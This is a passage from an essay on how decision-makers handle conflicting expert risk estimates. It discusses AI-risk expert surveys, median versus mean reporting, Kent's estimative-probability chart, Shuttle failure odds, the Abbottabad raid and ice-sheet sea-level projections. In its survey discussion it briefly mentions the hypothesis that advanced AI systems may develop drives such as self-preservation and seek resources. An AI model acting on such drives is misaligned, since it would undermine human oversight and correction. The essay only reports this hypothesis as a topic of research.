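After three rounds, the experts' typical forecasts clustered around "substantial" harm, but they still disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, where their estimates differed sharply. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, than about cybercrime. Since they had two chances to correct misunderstandings, much of this disagreement is probably real.

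The study also overstates agreement at the ends of its scales. Experts rated the vulnerability of different groups from 1 to 5, and the researchers declared consensus if more than 60% chose the median rating and at least 90% were within a point of it. If the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, because no higher rating exists, whereas very few may have chosen 3 when the median is 3. This is partly why the researchers found consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3.

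### Who answers

Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% completed the survey. Others nominated themselves, and experts rated only the risks they worked on. As with the experts in the 2022 tournament, this selection may have raised the estimates.

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 111 respondents from about 1,090 invitations. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control or switch off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Unfamiliarity with safety research explains little of this split. Respondents familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will seek similar means such as resources and survival, were less likely to believe that people overstate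 catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Giving respondents a five-minute text about AI risk also hardly changed their views, though such a short text is a weak test.

The wording of a statement can make the same sample look worried or relaxed. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone responded to both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Non-response adds a larger uncertainty. If only half of the non-respondents agreed with the first statement, agreement among everyone invited would be about 53%.

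### Median, mean or whole distribution

The Delphi team reported means, while the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reported medians. The same answers can give different impressions depending on which is reported. If 55 of 100 experts put a risk at 1%, 25 put it at 5% and 20 put it at 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.8%. A minister who hears only the median may conclude that experts think the danger is small.

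With the earlier 1,000-unit disaster, a government using the median would reject a measure that costs 30 units and removes the risk, while one using the mean would buy it. The mean is the better guide if the experts hold rival models, and the median is safer if the 20 high answers came from people who misread the question, as some panellists did with the scenarios, but a government can't tell from either number which is the case.

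Publishing the whole distribution would show the minister that a fifth of the experts disagree sharply with the rest, and their written explanations might show why. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. If the dissenting experts have seen worrying test results, the government should have someone repeat the tests. If they count the loss of democracy as a catastrophe and the others count only deaths, no test will resolve the disagreement, and the minister has to decide which outcomes the policy should prevent.

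## Four historical cases of conflicting risk estimates

Officials rarely see the full range of their experts' estimates, and one president who did see it complained that it confused him. Four cases, from Cold War intelligence, spaceflight, counter-terrorism and climate science, show how conflicting estimates reached decision-makers.

These four cases can't show how often the alarmed side is right, because historians and commissions study cases where something memorable followed. A safe launch that worried a few engineers doesn't get an inquiry. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probability, unless someone's estimate was extreme or people took the same risk many times. Both were true of the Space Shuttle. In the other three cases, the documents are most useful for tracing what happened to the disagreement before the decision.

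### Yugoslavia, 1951

Stalin broke with Yugoslavia's Communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, in 1948, and by early 1951 American officials feared an invasion. On 20 March, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast, called a National Intelligence Estimate. *Yugoslavia*, a CIA briefing paper from that spring, quotes the estimate's conclusion that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". The agencies expected any attack to come from Yugoslavia's Communist neighbours, with "unofficial" Soviet help.

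A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the drafting, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, although they had all agreed to the same sentence.

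The odds at those extremes differ by a factor of 16. The phrase was vague enough to cover both, so everyone could accept it. A pooled number would at least have changed if a member had changed their estimate, but the phrase could have stayed the same even if every member had dropped to 20%.

The agencies had also changed the wording from "real possibility" in a draft of 2 March, the CIA's *NIE-29 Yugoslavia Suggested Revision, Conclusions* (1951), to "serious possibility" in the final text. A reader can't tell whether the change raised or lowered the odds. Six weeks after the estimate appeared, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) repeated "serious possibility" with the agreement of every member of the committee that approved such estimates. By then, Kent had known for weeks that his own board disagreed about what the phrase meant.

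The confusion probably had little effect on the main decision, to arm Yugoslavia. That autumn, in the memorandum *Military and Economic Aid to Yugoslavia*, Webb (1951) reminded President Truman that he had approved the policy on 9 March, eleven days before the estimate came out, although officials may have seen the draft. The first shipments were worth $77.5 million. Assuming the weapons were certain to prevent an attack, they were worth buying at a 20% risk if the United States would have paid at least $388 million to avoid the attack, and at a 65% risk if it would have paid at least $119 million. A government already at war in Korea would probably have paid more than either amount. The difference between 20% and 65% mattered more for larger steps, such as preparing to defend Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons, which American planners were considering.

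Stalin never invaded. That outcome favours the board member who estimated 20% over the one who estimated 80% by 4 to 1, which is modest evidence, and it is still unclear from the archives how close an invasion came. *Dodging Armageddon*, a declassified article from a journal of the US National Security Agency, argues that Stalin planned an all-out attack, but that the danger peaked with exercises in Hungary in January 1951 and was already receding when the estimate appeared. The article relies heavily on Béla Király, a Hungarian general who later defected, and Mark Kramer disputes Király's claims in *Stalinism Revisited* (2009). Kramer finds that the Soviet bloc made only minimal preparations before the Korean War and then built up its forces massively in 1951 and 1952. According to the Hungarian study *Jugoszlávia elleni szovjet katonai támadás lehetősége a brit források tükrében*, British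 analysts thought a direct attack the least likely of four courses open to the Soviet Union.

The American response may also have changed the outcome. Kramer attributes Stalin's hesitation partly to fear of a war with the West, which grew as the United States and its allies moved closer to Yugoslavia. If military aid helped deter him, 65% could have been a sensible estimate of the danger without that aid.

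### Kent's chart

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by drawing up a chart that matched phrases to probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

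Using this chart, the board member at 20% would have wanted "probably not" and the one at 80% would have wanted "probable", so they would have discovered their disagreement before they could agree on a sentence. Kent reserved the word "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed "the poets", thought the chart gave language a false precision. Their best objection was that readers may not understand a word the way the writer defines it. Kent agreed that this was a serious problem and gave an example. If analysts see a 30% chance of something grave and follow the chart by calling it "improbable", readers will probably feel more reassured than the analysts intended. Kent eventually gave up hope of getting the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

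Numbers could mislead too. Officials once made Kent's office produce tables of how a foreign country might divide up a future stockpile of nuclear material, though he thought nobody could know. His staff wrote a warning and overprinted the tables in red in case someone separated them from the warning. This was a practical response to the worry that people will keep using numbers after forgetting the doubts of those who produced them.

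The chart is of little use for catastrophes because it has no phrase for probabilities between zero and about 2%. An adviser who thought a disaster had a 1-in-100 chance and one who thought it had a 1-in-100,000 chance would both have had no phrase for their estimates.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed by a factor of about 1,000 over the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986, reported their estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

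The records didn't support the managers' estimate. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two of these rockets, which doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crews, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

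Officials also treated each safe flight as evidence of safety. On earlier missions, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case, the erosion went a third of the way through the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The design has failed even though the bridge still stands, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

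The Shuttle's safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Before *Challenger*'s last mission, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the risk was 1 in 100, a run like that had a 79% chance, so it favoured the managers' figure by less than 1.3 to 1. The loss of the next flight favoured the engineers' figure by about 1,000 to 1.

NASA never combined the two estimates. Feynman suggested that managers either exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. NASA gradually loosened its rules for certifying flights to keep launches on schedule. It also invited ordinary citizens aboard, including the teacher Christa McAuliffe, who died on *Challenger*.

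The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost a second orbiter, *Columbia*, in 2003. The table compares how well each estimate fits that record, including two that pool the engineers' and managers' figures.

| Estimate of the risk per flight | Value | Chance of exactly 2 losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 24% |
| Linear pool | 1 in 200 | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool | about 1 in 3,100 | 0.09% |
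| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009% |

This is the clearest result of the four cases, and it would hold even if the assumptions changed a lot. The actual risk varied, since NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986, and two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any average risk from about 0.2% to 5% per flight. But the managers' figure is far below that range. The record shows that the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about right, though it doesn't prove that it was exact.

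Averaging the two probabilities would have given an estimate within a factor of three of the actual rate, while averaging the log odds would have given one too low by a factor of nearly 50. The managers had no separate evidence to justify their low estimate, but the logarithmic pool gave it as much influence as the engineers' estimate.

Engineers disagreed with one another about the risk from the Shuttle's main engines, which had a separate design. NASA management put the chance that the engines would cause a failure at 1 in 100,000 per mission, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100.

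Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, this gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. A Shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he concluded that the chance of losing a mission to engine failure was at least about 1 in 500.

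The main engines caused neither shuttle loss. If the risk had been 1 in 100, as the independent engineer estimated, there would have been a 26% chance of 135 flights without an engine-caused loss, compared with almost 100% at the managers' figure. The record therefore favors the managers' estimate over the engineer's by nearly 4 to 1, but it can't distinguish the managers' estimate from the manufacturer's. Feynman's 1 in 500 also fits the record well. Readers who know only about the booster failure that destroyed *Challenger* may conclude too quickly that the more worried engineer is always right.

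### Abbottabad, 2011

After its intelligence failures over Iraq, the US government required analysts to attach probabilities to their judgements, much as Kent had wanted. In spring 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send Navy SEALs to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. In one meeting, according to the journalist Mark Bowden, the leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%. The agency's deputy director for intelligence, Michael Morell, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or 30%.

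Obama reportedly complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". He put the odds that bin Laden was in the compound at 50-50 and later ordered the raid. On 2 May, the SEALs found bin Laden there and killed him.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that the president had no need to be confused, because a range of probabilities always implies a single number. Suppose you have to choose between two urns without knowing which is which. One gives a 40% chance of drawing a winning red marble and the other gives 80%, so your chance of winning is 60%. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible estimates for Abbottabad, the president should also treat the chance as 60%, because any lower figure would give the 40% estimate extra weight. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that people often lean towards caution when probabilities are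 unclear.

The urns stand for rival estimates, and the linear pool suits that case. Abbottabad fits it fairly well, since the advisers were largely judging the same intelligence rather than each holding an independent clue.

Bowden's account doesn't give everyone's estimate, but a plausible panel of ten might have one person at 95%, six at 80%, and one each at 60%, 40% and 30%. The linear pool is then 70.5%, the logarithmic pool 74% and the median 80%, all well above 50%. Averaging only two estimates, 80% and 30%, would give 50% if the lower one got 60% of the weight. In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Jeffrey Friedman objected that the president's 50-50 estimate gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates.

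But Friedman was speaking three years after everybody learned that bin Laden was there. In April 2011, the president couldn't know whether the person who estimated 30% was being timid or had noticed a weakness in the case that the others had missed. A weighted average also needs someone to choose the weights, and analysts who had just been through the Iraq failure had reason to take the sceptics seriously. The argument is stronger for an equal-weight average, which would have needed no such judgement and would also have been above 50%.

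The average would not have changed the decision. Obama ordered the raid even though he said he thought the odds were 50-50, so he would also have ordered it at 70%. The higher estimate would have mattered only if raiding the wrong house had been between 1 and 2.4 times as bad as finding bin Laden was good. In that case, a president who put the odds at 50% would have refused a raid that was worth ordering at 70.5%.

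In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay doubts that Obama's coin flip remark stated a probability, and reads it as an admission that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama's later remark that the numbers "disguised uncertainty" supports this reading. Even so, ordering the raid implied that he thought the chance was high enough to justify the danger. He only had to be confident that it was above the break-even point, and nearly everyone's estimate in the room may have been above that point.

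Friedman and Zeckhauser's second proposal answers the president's complaint better than the average does. They recommend that analysts give one probability and then say how far new information could shift it. Suppose a successful raid was worth 100 units, a raid on the wrong house was worth −100, and the chance of success was 60%. Raiding at once was then worth 20 units on average. If another week of surveillance would move the estimate to either 95% or 10%, waiting would be worth about 53, because the president could call off the raid if the news was bad. He should wait, unless bin Laden had more than about a 62% chance of leaving first. If no new information was likely, he should act immediately. A president can't tell from a range of 30% to 95% whether new information is likely, since advisers can disagree widely about evidence that will never improve.

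The outcome does not prove that the most confident adviser judged best. It supports the 95% estimate over the 30% estimate by only about 3 to 1. If the compound had been empty, the same people might now be an example of overconfidence, although their reasoning would have been the same.

### Ice sheets and sea level, 2007 to 2021

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the late twentieth century and the 2090s. Scientists couldn't agree about the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, so the panel left the disputed part out of this range and assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models of the time couldn't reproduce that acceleration.

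The IPCC's scientists disclosed the omission, labelling the range as excluding rapid changes in ice flow. They wrote that if the flow increased in step with warming, it would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper figures. They also said they couldn't rule out larger rises, but knew too little to give a best estimate or an upper limit. Still, the previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. Anyone who compared only the two ranges would have thought the worst case had become milder, although scientists had become less sure about it.

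Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer later interviewed people involved and traced how an earlier consensus on West Antarctica had broken down. In a 2012 article, they attributed this partly to the new observations and partly to how the IPCC had chosen and organised its writing groups. The same experts might therefore have produced a numerical estimate if they had been grouped differently.

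Oppenheimer and three colleagues had already criticised the result in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They argued that policymakers anchor on numerical estimates and also need to know about the extreme possibilities that a search for consensus leaves out. They wanted assessments to explore disagreement more fully, including by questioning experts in a structured way.

There is a case for the IPCC's choice, because an invented upper limit would have looked more scientific than it was. But an engineer who designed a sea wall from the 59 centimetres alone would have neglected faster ice flow entirely, and how much that mattered would depend on the price of a higher wall. The IPCC could have included the extra 10 to 20 centimetres in the main range and kept the warning about larger rises. Some planners did allow for more. In 2008, a Dutch government committee advised the Netherlands to prepare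 for a rise of 65 to 130 centimetres along its coast by 2100, including the sinking of the land.

In 2019, Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues published the judgements of 22 ice-sheet specialists, which they had combined with Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the method that weights experts by their answers to test questions. These were the results for 2100 if the world warms by 5°C:

| Rise by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
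|---|---|---|
| From the ice sheets | 51 cm | 178 cm |
| Total sea-level rise | 111 cm | 238 cm |

The range is lopsided, with the 95th-percentile estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise more than three times the median. A government that planned only for the median would therefore miss most of the danger. Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider scenarios in which sea level rises by more than 2 metres this century.

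The upper end is also the hardest part to check, as in any panel that the Classical Model tests on only a few questions. Cooke (2022) writes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, and that the tails of their judgements are "poorly constrained". The panel's 238 centimetres is therefore a summary of informed opinion rather than a tested limit.

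The IPCC took a middle course in its 2021 report. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. It stated separately that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets, and it showed this possibility as a dashed line on its main sea-level chart. The higher projections drew partly on the 2019 panel.

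This was an improvement on 2007, because the disputed outcome now had a number and appeared on the chart. But the dashed line had no agreed probability. Like Kent's "possible", it alerted planners to something important without giving odds. The panel's median estimate of total sea-level rise was 111 centimetres, above the top of the IPCC's likely range. Part of that gap arose because the panel assumed more warming than the IPCC's central estimate of 4.4°C for very high emissions, and the rest reflects a disagreement about the ice.

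The 2007 range for sea-level rise by 2100 assumed a constant rate of ice flow, and there is already evidence against that assumption. The IPCC's 2021 report found that the ice sheets lost ice four times as fast in 2010–2019 as in 1992–1999. This doesn't show that a rise of 2 metres is likely, so a city choosing between a barrier for 1 metre and one for 2 metres still has to decide how much weight to give the experts' highest estimates.
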